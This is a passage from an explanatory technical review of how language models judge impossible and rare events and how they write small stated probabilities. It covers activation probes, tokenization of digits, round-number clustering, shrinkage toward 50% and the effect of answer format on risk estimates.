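In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the events into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable ones. Their answers matched the researchers' labels for 96% of probable events, 55% of improbable ones, 63% of impossible ones and 83% of inconceivable ones. Random guessing would match 25%. Most disagreements involved neighbouring categories. People called improbable events probable 36% of the time and impossible events nonsense 24% of the time.

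In the second experiment, 50 people rated how likely someone was to do each thing, using a slider from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones and 4.2 for inconceivable ones, with no difference between the last two in statistical tests. These ratings aren't percentage chances, since nobody thinks there is a 45.6% chance that a given person will chill a drink with snow. The slider also showed no numbers, so people could hardly have used it to show that they considered one event a thousand times less likely than another.

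The third experiment used three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. For each ending, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens. They also tested ∞-gram, a program that estimates probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text. For every neural model, the categories' average scores fell in the expected order, with ungrammatical endings lowest.

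The table shows how far the average log-probability per token fell at each step, after a statistical adjustment for how common the ending is in ordinary text:

| Step | ∞-gram | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama 3, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable to improbable | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Improbable to impossible | 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Impossible to inconceivable | 0.39 | 1.51 | 1.30 |
| Inconceivable to ungrammatical | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.95 |

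Every step was clearly different from zero for the neural models, but for ∞-gram only the last step was statistically significant, and barely so. The neural models must therefore have learned more than how often particular words appear together. Word frequency can't explain the result either, because the inconceivable endings were more common in text than the others.

Assuming natural logarithms, Llama's step of 1.40 means that a typical token in an impossible ending is about a quarter as probable as one in an improbable ending. The factor between probable and impossible endings is about 13 per token, or about 2,200 for an ending of three tokens. The corresponding ratio for the events themselves has no upper limit, since nobody has ever baked a cake inside a freezer. The ratio for text should be smaller because, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman note, people write fiction and use words loosely, and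 someone might say they had "baked" a tiramisu in the fridge.

The gap in probability between impossible and inconceivable events is harder to interpret as information about likelihood. If neither can happen, both have a true probability of zero, yet Llama gives a typical token in the inconceivable ending just over a quarter of the probability it gives one in the impossible ending. The difference probably reflects how badly the words fit together. Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest that people may recognize inconceivable events without estimating a probability, much as a computer program rejects a request for the square root of "dog" without calculating anything, but they leave the question open.

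The models' probabilities predicted the human ratings across all the categories. But within the impossible and inconceivable categories, the probabilities varied widely while nearly all the ratings stayed near zero. An unusually low string probability in these categories therefore doesn't mean that people consider the event unusually unlikely.

Low string probability doesn't reliably indicate what is wrong with a sentence either. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested eight models and found lower probabilities for semantically odd sentences than for ungrammatical ones, the opposite of the order in *Shades of Zero*. The order presumably depends on how obvious the errors are. An error like the one in "chilling a drink using onto" may lower a sentence's probability much more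 than a small agreement error does.

### When models prefer the impossible

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated three properties that usually go together: whether an event is possible, whether it is typical, and whether the sentence's final word is related to the rest of it. One of the English sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings. "Doctor" is possible, typical and related. "Patient" is possible and related but not typical, and "guest" is possible but neither typical nor related. "Medication" and "stamp" are both impossible because objects can't discover anything, but only "medication" is related to the context.

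They tested dozens of base models from ten families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence the higher string probability, so guessing would score 50%. Each comparison used 154 pairs of English sentences, and the ranges below run from the worst model to the best:

| Possible ending | Against a related impossible ending ("medication") | Against an unrelated impossible ending ("stamp") |
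|---|---|---|
| Typical and related ("doctor") | 86–98% | 95–100% |
| Atypical but related ("patient") | 69–79% | 87–99% |
| Atypical and unrelated ("guest") | 17–43% | 68–85% |

In the hardest comparison, every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability more than half the time. Llama-3.1-8B gave "doctor"-type endings a higher probability than impossible "medication"-type endings 98% of the time, but did so for "guest"-type endings only 31% of the time. A similar test with 57 pairs in Mandarin gave accuracies of 22% to 50%.

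An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that being possible makes a word 4 times as probable, and being related to the context makes it 10 times as probable. "Patient" is then 4 times as probable as "medication" and 40 times as probable as "stamp", but "medication" is 2.5 times as probable as "guest". The model has some information about what is possible, but relatedness has a larger effect on its probabilities.

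Models also did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. Relatedness still had an effect after Michaelov and colleagues controlled for word frequency and typicality.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. In ten sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on the hardest comparison never rose above chance during training, though it generally rose on the others. Google's Gemma 2 models scored only 17% and 18% on the hardest comparison, compared with 40% and 41% for the first Gemma models. All of these are base models, and the newest dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

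### How much of the conflict comes from the sentences

Relatedness probably accounts for most of the difference between these two studies. *Shades of Zero* did not compare unrelated possible endings with related impossible ones, and its improbable endings often suit the context well, such as using snow to chill a drink. When both events in a pair are equally related to the context, the models in Michaelov and colleagues' tests give the possible event a higher probability in 68% to 85% of pairs. That agrees with the order in *Shades of Zero*, but the models still rank many individual pairs the wrong way round.

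Differences in how the studies report their results add to the apparent conflict. *Shades of Zero* mainly compares category averages, which can differ clearly even when the probabilities of many individual sentences overlap. Michaelov and colleagues count each pair as right or wrong. They also compare whole-sentence probabilities without averaging over tokens, so a final word that takes more tokens may be at a disadvantage.

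The type of impossibility can't explain the models' failures. A discoverer must be a living thing, so a medication that discovers a cure is closer to what *Shades of Zero* calls inconceivable than to what it calls impossible. Models gave inconceivable events the lowest probabilities of the paper's four categories, so these pairs should have been easier to get right.

The failure matters for rare events because many of them combine things that people seldom write about together. An explorer giving a car a parking ticket is possible but strange, yet the models tended to assign a higher probability to a brake giving the ticket, which is impossible. Neither study attached a true probability to any event, so the results show how models order events from ordinary to impossible, but not whether string probability distinguishes an event at 0.5% from one at 0.005%.

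### Reading plausibility from activations

A model might represent whether an event is possible even if its string probability is dominated by something else. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this information in models' activations. They worked as follows:

1. Give the model two matched sentences from different categories, such as a probable and an impossible one, and record its activations at the final full stop.
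2. Subtract one set of activations from the other.
3. Average these differences over all the pairs. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call a modal difference vector.
4. For a new pair of sentences, measure how far each one's activations lie along that direction, and compare the two.

They built the vectors from the *Shades of Zero* sentences and tested them on three other sets, including the English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used. In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors separated every pair of categories at least as well as string probability did. The difference was clearest when the impossible word was more closely related to the context than the possible one, as with research funded by a "microscope" rather than a "traveler". The vectors separated these pairs reliably, while string probability was systematically wrong. Both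 methods worked well on reversed sentences like the one about the teacher and the laptop.

In smaller models the results were mixed, and string probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. The comparison also favours the vectors somewhat, because Lepori and colleagues built them from labelled examples, while string probability used none. But the test sentences included kinds of impossibility absent from those examples, so the vectors captured more than a single narrow pattern.

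Lepori and colleagues also used the activations to predict what share of people would call an event possible. These are some of their examples from Gemma-2-9B:

| "Someone is about to …" | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from string probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
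| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

String probability hardly distinguishes staying awake for five days from staying awake for five years, probably because the two sentences differ by only one ordinary word. The activation method had an advantage over string probability because it used three numbers per sentence instead of one, but it also did better than other methods that used three numbers taken from the activations.

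A model may not use the information that researchers find in its activations. As a first test of this, Lepori and colleagues added a scaled-up vector to the activations of two models as the models generated text. Given "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma-2-2B normally continued with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the vector for impossible events, its continuations included "new song" and "snake". This suggests that the vector influences what the model writes, though other examples were less convincing. With the vector for inconceivable events, Llama-3.2-3B still wrote that someone hit a ball with a "bat".

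*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) found weaker signs of the same kind in Gemma 3 4B, using 85 statements based on contradictions, paradoxes and philosophical puzzles. A simple classifier that read the model's activations separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lee cautions that this doesn't establish the model has a concept of impossibility. The study also didn't compare activations with string probability or include a category for events that are merely unlikely.

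Activations may do better partly because they separate grammar from plausibility, whereas a low string probability could reflect a problem with either. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes classifiers that learned to recognize grammatical sentences from plausible examples. Their accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on average when the sentences were implausible, so they could judge a sentence's grammar with little interference from what it described.

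The activation studies recover a category or a ranking. The 25% for staying awake for five years is a prediction of how many people would call it possible, and is a poor guide to how likely it is to happen. To get a probability below one percent, researchers would have to match positions along a direction in the activations to events of known frequency, which none of these studies attempted. Wagner and Abend recommend the more direct method of having the model write the probability in its answer.

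## How a model writes a small number, and where a floor comes from

A model writes a stated probability one token at a time. The size of a small number depends mainly on how many zeros come before its first nonzero digit, so one token can change the answer by a factor of ten. Models also reuse a few round values, which is called clustering. Their answers may have a floor, a smallest nonzero value that they rarely or never go below.

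### Writing "0.02%" one token at a time

If each digit and symbol is a separate token, a model needs five tokens to write "0.02%". The table follows them in order, with invented token probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Token probability | What the choice settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "0" | 40% | The answer is below 1% |
| "0" | "." | 95% | The answer is not simply "0%" |
| "0." | "0" | 30% | The answer is below 0.1% |
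| "0.0" | "2" | 15% | The answer is at least 0.02% and below 0.03% |
| "0.02" | "%" | 80% | The answer is exactly 0.02% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives the string "0.02%" a probability of 1.4%. If the first token is "1", the answer may be 1%, 10% or 15%, but it can no longer be below one percent.

The first three token probabilities multiply to 11.4%, the total probability of all answers that begin "0.0". Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* to calculate the probability of a range without listing every number in it. They add leading zeros so that every number has the same length. With three digits, for example, 7 becomes "007", and the probability of an answer from 440 to 449 is the probability of starting with "44".

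Ordinary training ignores how much a misplaced digit changes a number. It raises the probability of whichever token comes next in the training text. If the text contains "0.02%", training treats a "2" straight after the decimal point like any other wrong token, although it would make the number ten times too large. Yan and colleagues also train models with a score based on numerical distance, but 0.02% and 0.2% are only 0.18 percentage points apart, which is less than the distance between 50% and 51%.

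Their method also works with values spaced by equal ratios, which suit small probabilities better than evenly spaced ones. With equal ratios, nearly 780 of a thousand values between one in a billion and 1 would be below one percent, compared with 10 if they were evenly spaced. They tested the method on molecular measurements and the running times of programs, but not on the probabilities of events.

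Models split numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Olmo3 mostly groups the digits after a decimal point in threes. Olmo3 would probably write the "002" in "0.002%" as one token, where Qwen3 would need three. For Anthropic's Claude models, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found token counts consistent with grouping digits in threes from the start of a number. A model with three-digit tokens chooses in one step between "002" and "200", which differ by a factor of 100. None of these papers tested whether the grouping affects the accuracy of small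 stated probabilities.

### Rebuilding the distribution over answers

A reply contains only one number, but the token probabilities can show which other numbers the model might have written. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) rebuilt the full distribution over answers for seven models that had to choose a whole number from 0 to 30 in resource-sharing games. For models with one token per digit, they calculated the probability of a two-digit number by multiplying the token probabilities of its digits.

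The calculation must also account for where each number ends, because otherwise the probability of "2" would include the probabilities of "20" and "23". Montero-Porras and colleagues counted "2" as a complete answer only when the next token ended the reply. *LLM Processes* (2024) deals with the same problem by putting an end marker after every number.

Here is an invented example for a model that must answer with a whole percentage:

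| First token | What follows | Answer | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" (6%) | End (100%) | 0% | 6% |
| "1" (45%) | End (40%) | 1% | 18% |
| "1" (45%) | "0", then end (35%) | 10% | 16% |
| "1" (45%) | "5", then end (15%) | 15% | 7% |
| "2" (25%) | End (90%) | 2% | 22.5% |
| "5" (20%) | End (80%) | 5% | 16% |

The most likely answer is 2%. At temperature 0, however, the model would answer 1%, because it would write "1", the most likely first token, and then stop. The 6% in the first row is the chance that the model answers "0%", not the chance that the event is impossible.

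Montero-Porras and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens at each position. They excluded cases where the valid answers among those tokens totalled less than 90% probability. The remaining 10% could contain every answer below one percent, though the rule is sensible for common answers. If "0" is not among the five most likely first tokens, a tester can't see any decimal that begins with it. Montero-Porras and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the GPT models so that it could not determine the number before the answer began.

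### Clustering on round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer about 3,100 questions and rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions came from three datasets covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

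Between 89% and 97% of each model's ratings were multiples of five. Unusual scales lowered that share. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of the ratings, though they are only 7 of the 36 whole numbers. The smaller Qwen3 model gave ratings clearly outside that scale 21% of the time.

Dai and Wang also examined the five most likely tokens at the point where two of the models wrote their ratings. Multiples of five held 92.4% of those tokens' combined probability in Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% in the larger Qwen3 model, so the clustering doesn't come only from always picking the most likely token. At temperature 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings on one dataset were still multiples of five. The Qwen3 figure is harder to interpret, because a model that writes one digit at a time starts both 95 and 97 with "9", and Dai and Wang don't explain how they counted such tokens.

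These ratings measured confidence in answers, and most were high. The middle 90% of each model's ratings spanned at most 12.4 points of the scale, and the most common value was always 90, 95 or 100. The same models would probably also round small event probabilities, perhaps to 1%, 5% and 10%, or to 0.1% and 0.01% when they use decimals. But the study can't show which small values they would favour, or whether they would have a floor. Rounding to the nearest five would turn 1% into 0%.

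In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave each of 19 models a whole number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they asked the model to turn the phrase back into a number. From 26 different starting numbers, the models returned only 8 to 23 different values.

Using few values makes some error unavoidable. If a model uses k evenly spaced values, each covers a stretch of 100/k percentage points, and the average distance from a probability in that stretch to its centre is a quarter of the stretch's length, or 25/k. That is 3.1 points for 8 values and 1.1 points for 23. Even the smaller error is larger than the whole range from 0% to 1%. A model could do better near zero by placing more of its values there, but Petridis and colleagues used only whole numbers, so they couldn't measure anything between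 0% and 1%.

When asked what probability the word "impossible" expresses, the models almost always answered with 0 or a number very near it. They can therefore write zero, but it remains unclear how small their nonzero answers can get.

### Whole percentages and familiar numbers

The simplest source of a floor is an answer format that allows only whole percentages. Ordinary rounding would turn the 0.024% probability of four of a kind into 0%. But some prompts, including the one Petridis and colleagues used, define 0 to mean that the event will definitely not happen, so the smallest answer for an unlikely but possible event is 1%. This floor comes entirely from the format, so even a model that can estimate smaller probabilities would have it.

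Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20 because ratings on it better separated right answers from wrong ones. But that scale would be worse for rare events, since its smallest nonzero value corresponds to 5%. Allowing decimals may not be enough to fix this. When Dai and Wang left out the request for a whole number in pilot tests, only about 8% of the ratings contained a decimal or a range. Other formats, such as "1 in N", may have different effects.

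A second possible source is the frequency of numbers in training text. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted percentages in part of the Pile, a large collection of training text for language models. They found peaks at 0%, 50%, 95% and 100%, and at other multiples of 5 and 10. Many of these percentages don't express a probability, but come from computer code or from phrases such as "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval".

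Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, compared the frequency of percentages in several kinds of text with the confidence values that six commercial models stated. The rank correlations were positive but often weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.47. The researchers couldn't check whether the models had trained on those texts.

Ulmer and colleagues also review research on why people round. Round numbers are easier to use and show that the speaker is approximating, while an unrounded number implies precision. Someone guessing a small risk will therefore probably write "1%" or "less than 1%", and will write "0.02%" only after a measurement or calculation. If forecasters also avoid extreme values, text will contain even fewer very small guesses. A model trained on such text could learn that "1%" is the usual way to describe a small risk.

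Yan and colleagues' work helps explain why more text of this kind would not solve the problem. A model can learn from rounded numbers how often values fall within a range, but not where in the range they fall. A model trained directly on the rounded numbers learns to reproduce them.

Still, number frequency explains clustering better than it explains a floor. A model may write "1%" too often and still write "0.01%" when that answer is warranted. A bias toward certain digits doesn't produce a floor either. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that numbers in a large training collection roughly follow Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The models they tested on arithmetic also wrote small digits too often. In a stated probability, this bias might turn 0.09% into 0.01%, but it wouldn't keep the answer above 1%.

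### Shrinkage toward the middle

A third possible source is a tendency to pull every estimate toward 50%. The Bayesian Sampler, which psychologists developed to explain human probability judgments, describes one way this could happen:

1. The person imagines or recalls N cases, and the event happens in x of them. If its underlying probability is p, the average value of x is Np.
2. The person combines these cases with a prior expectation centred on 50%. Mathematically, this works like adding b cases in which the event happened and b in which it did not.
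3. The estimate is the share of all these cases in which the event happened, (x + b)/(N + 2b).

Replacing x with its average gives

average estimate = (Np + b) / (N + 2b).

With N = 10 and b = 1, this is (10p + 1)/12. An event with a probability of zero then gets an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3%, and nothing can get a lower one. The lowest possible estimate in general is b/(N + 2b), so it falls as the number of cases grows or the prior weakens:

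| N | b | Lowest possible estimate | Average estimate for four of a kind (0.024%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.98% | 1.0% |
| 98 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.02% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.034% |

Even with 10,000 cases, the estimate for four of a kind is about 40% too high. With 10 cases and b = 1, events at 1% and 0.01% get average estimates of 9.2% and 8.3%, so a hundredfold difference almost disappears. Repeating the question wouldn't help, because ten imagined poker hands would contain no four of a kind 99.8% of the time, so the estimate would be 8.3% nearly every time.

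Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for shrinkage in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and about combinations of each pair. They then checked whether the answers fitted together. For any two events A and B, for example,

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

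Shrinkage raises the intercept of every estimate by b/(N + 2b). This sum adds two estimates and subtracts one, so one extra b/(N + 2b) remains. With N = 10 and b = 1, the sum should be 8.3 percentage points instead of zero. The excess should be twice as large in a sum with two more positive terms than negative ones, and zero in a sum with equal numbers of each.

The models' answers broadly followed this pattern, as people's do. Answers to repeated questions also varied most for probabilities near 50% and least near 0% and 100%, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts. Larger models showed less shrinkage.

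This is evidence of a pull toward the middle, but it doesn't show that the models use anything like the Bayesian Sampler. In a rival theory, people draw cases without any prior but misread each one with probability d. The average estimate is then d + (1 − 2d)p, which is the same line as (10p + 1)/12 when d is 1/12. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't separate the two theories. They favour the Bayesian Sampler because next-token prediction resembles Bayesian inference under certain assumptions, though they accept that one of these may not strictly hold for tokens.

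A rounding floor could also make the sums positive. If a model answered 1% to all three questions in the example, the sum would be one percentage point. The models are also several generations old, and many of the events were fairly common, so applying the result to current models' probabilities below one percent is an extrapolation. A model that can calculate the answer, as it can for a poker hand, doesn't need to estimate it from imagined cases.

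### Telling the sources apart

The fourth possible source of a floor is training that clips probabilities before scoring them. If the scoring rule replaces every stated probability below 1% with 1%, an answer of 0.01% gets the same reward as an answer of 1%. The reward therefore neither encourages nor penalizes going below 1%.

All four could produce an answer of 1%, but they predict different results in further tests:

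| Possible source | Expected pattern | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-percentage format | Only 0% or 1% for events below one percent | Ask for an answer with four decimal places |
| Familiar numbers | Peaks at round values, with some answers between and below them | Compare the probabilities of neighbouring answers, such as 0.1% and 0.13% |
| Shrinkage | Low probabilities too high and high ones too low | Ask about events with known odds near 0% and near 100% |
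| Clipped rewards | No learning from the reward below the minimum | Compare the model before and after that training |

The sources can also combine. Shrinkage might raise an estimate from 0.02% to 0.8%, and a whole-percentage format would then round it to 1%. The studies of clustering and shrinkage did not test for either effect below one percent, so they can't show how much each source contributes to a floor there.

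### When a higher number is reasonable

A stated probability that is higher than a calculated one is not always a mistake, because the calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

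P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an engineer calculates that a dam has a one-in-a-million chance of failing this year. There is a 1% chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk of failure is 10%. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes 1% × 10%, or 0.1%, to the probability of failure. This makes the overall probability about 0.1%, a thousand times the calculated figure.

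Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in top journals. They also discuss an argument of about 30 steps that put the risk of a particle collider producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider and concludes that the upper limit on its risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

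One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated probability is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher. At moderate probabilities the effect is negligible, and a correction might change 10% to 10.001%.

None of this justifies a single floor for every question, because the correction depends on how likely a flaw is and how likely the event would be if there were one, and both vary widely. Many people have independently checked the count of poker hands. Even if there were a 0.1% chance that the count was wrong, and four of a kind then had a probability of 0.1%, the estimate for four of a kind would rise only from 0.024% to 0.0241%. If someone's calculation of the crash risk for a particular airline flight were wrong, the natural fallback would be the base rate for crashes, which is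 below one in a million, not 10%.

A second argument can also reduce the correction. If the engineer's colleague reached the same result by an independent method with its own 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.01%. If the risk of failure in that case were still 10%, the correction would fall from 0.1% to 0.001%.

A universal floor would also give impossible results. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, giving every ticket a 1% chance would imply 10,000 winners. Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million.

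For a language model, the chance of a flaw includes the chance of its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b failed on about 1 in 4,000 variants of a school arithmetic problem. That is a good reason to distrust a one-in-a-billion result from a long calculation by that model, but a much weaker reason to change 0.024% to 1%. A user who sees only "0.1%" can't tell whether it already allows for mistakes, and may allow for them twice. The model could avoid this by giving the calculated probability and its allowance for error separately.

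## How wording and answer format change a small stated probability

The wording of a question can change people's estimates of a rare event by several orders of magnitude. The best-known example comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the chance of disasters such as human extinction (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

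The organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, members of the same sample saw ten examples of known odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then gave their estimates by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median this time was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

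The two versions differed in both answer format and example values, so either or both could have caused the drop. One reader of the announcement attributed it to the format, thinking that people associate percentages with everyday chances and odds with lotteries, while another suspected the very rare examples. An Institute staff member wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller for the tournament's own forecasters. The survey results also can't establish which median is closer to the truth.

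### Percentages, decimals and odds

A change of answer format shouldn't change the probability. Four of a kind has a probability of 0.024%, which is also 0.00024, 1 in 4,165 or about 10^−3.6. But each format rounds this value differently:

| Answer format | Four of a kind after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole percentage | 0% | The event becomes impossible |
| Percentage with two decimals | 0.02% | 17% too low |
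| "1 in N", with N rounded to one digit and zeros | 1 in 4,000 | 4% too high |
| Whole power of ten | 10⁻⁴ | 58% too low |

The format "1 in N" suits rare events because rounding N changes the probability by a similar proportion at 1 in 40 and at 1 in 4 million. It works less well for common events because, if N is a whole number, it can't express any probability between 33% and 50%. The zeros that set the size of the probability come first in "0.02%" but last in "1 in 4,000". Models may give round values such as 1 in 1,000 too often, just as they do with 0.1%.

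No published study seems to have asked language models about the same rare events in both percentages and odds. Two related experiments found that format had little effect, but they tested higher probabilities. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave five models problems about an imperfect test for something that is true of 1%, 10% or 30% of cases. Some versions gave the information as probabilities and others as counts out of 10,000, which people find easier. The models' single direct answers were close to correct in both versions, probably because the models could calculate them. The lowest correct answer was 8.3%, and the answer format was the same in both versions.

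Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions with four models from 2024. A prompt for frequency-based reasoning improved the Brier score, the average squared error, by 0.014, and a warning about round numbers worsened it by 0.011. Neither difference was statistically significant. The average forecast was between 42% and 48% for every prompt, and changes near zero barely affect the Brier score. For example, answering 1% for four of a kind instead of 0.024% adds only about 0.0001 to the expected score.

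Letting models use decimals doesn't ensure that they give small probabilities. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The prompt requested a number between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as the model needed. The models' median answer was 10.0%. Without the lowest and highest 5% of models, the answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. An earlier survey had put the same question to 1,321 AI researchers. Their median was lower, at 5%, but they disagreed far more, and the same range for them ran from 0% to 70%.

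Nobody knows the true probability, so Kauk's result doesn't show that the models were unable to state a lower one. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and published estimates in the training data may have influenced many more. Kauk used one English wording and one answer format, so the study doesn't test framing, but it would be easy to repeat with answers in the form "1 in X".

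Some systems can't go below one percent no matter how the question is worded. Jev, a system from TypeSafe, answers with a probability instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites an analysis of 2.4 million of Jev's answers in which every probability was a multiple of 0.01 and none was zero, so none was below 1%.

### Words in place of numbers

A model can also answer with a phrase such as "very unlikely", but then someone has to decide what it means. Petridis and colleagues also gave their 19 models 11 such expressions, ten times each, and compared the models' numbers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, with "impossible" at or near zero. Most models gave "improbable" and "unlikely" higher numbers than people do. If a model calls a side effect improbable, a reader may therefore assume a lower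 risk than the number the model would have given.

The numbers for a phrase and its opposite added up to less than 100. The models' averages for "very unlikely" and "very likely" totalled about 96, compared with 93 for people. For "improbable" and "probable", the totals were 91 for the models and 84 for people. The shortfall could come from either phrase or both, and ordinary words don't have to be exact complements.

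The models could answer only in whole numbers, so their answers don't show whether they would use "very unlikely" for a risk of 0.5%, 0.001% or both. Context may also change what a phrase means. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it was attached to a statement the models treated as true. Asking for the number directly avoids having to interpret a phrase.

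### Example values in the prompt

An example about an unrelated event contains no evidence about the event in question, so the estimate shouldn't move toward the number in the example. The example might still improve the answer by making clear that very small numbers are acceptable. We can tell whether a shift is an improvement only by testing on events with known odds.

Jhang measured the pull of irrelevant numbers on estimates of factual quantities. Before asking for an estimate, the prompt mentioned a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low and described it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The effect is

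anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)].

An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect, and 1 means the estimates changed by the same factor as the numbers. The average index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, so these averages correspond to estimates that differed by a factor of about 2.15 for Qwen3-8B and by about 3% for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices.

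The same index would work for small probabilities because it depends only on ratios. But Jhang's quantities were not probabilities, and a random number is unlikely to influence a model that already knows the fact. The numbers were also close to the true values, whereas the examples in the public survey ranged from 50% to 0.00001%. A model that is not influenced by a number 1.5 times too high may still be influenced by a list of very rare events when it has no firm estimate of its own.

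### Separating format from examples

A commenter on the tournament's announcement proposed an experiment that would separate the two explanations. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for dying by lightning. The other would see odds for more common events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. The same test would work on models. These results are invented:

| Answer format | Common examples | Rare examples |
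|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1% | 0.1% |
| "1 in N" | 1 in 500 (0.2%) | 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) |

The estimate falls by a factor of 50 from the top left cell to the bottom right. The other two cells show that the format accounts for a factor of 5 and the examples for a factor of 10. Without those cells, we couldn't rule out that either one caused the entire change. The test should also include prompts with no examples, because even common examples may raise or lower the answer.

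The probability of being dealt four of a kind in a five-card poker hand is a good control because it can be calculated exactly. A model that calculates it should answer 0.024% under every prompt. If the answer changes with the format, the model is probably guessing or making conversion errors. The tester would then need events whose frequency is known but hard to calculate, such as a birth of triplets. The tester should send each prompt many times, in separate conversations, and compare the logarithms of the answers.

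### Asking for the complement

The probabilities of an event and its complement should add up to 100%, but asking a model for the complement is a poor way to estimate the probability of a rare event, because rounding can cause a large relative error. A five-card hand is something other than four of a kind 99.976% of the time. If a model rounds this down to 99.9%, subtracting from 100% gives 0.1% for four of a kind, which is about four times too high. If it rounds down to 99%, the result is 1%.

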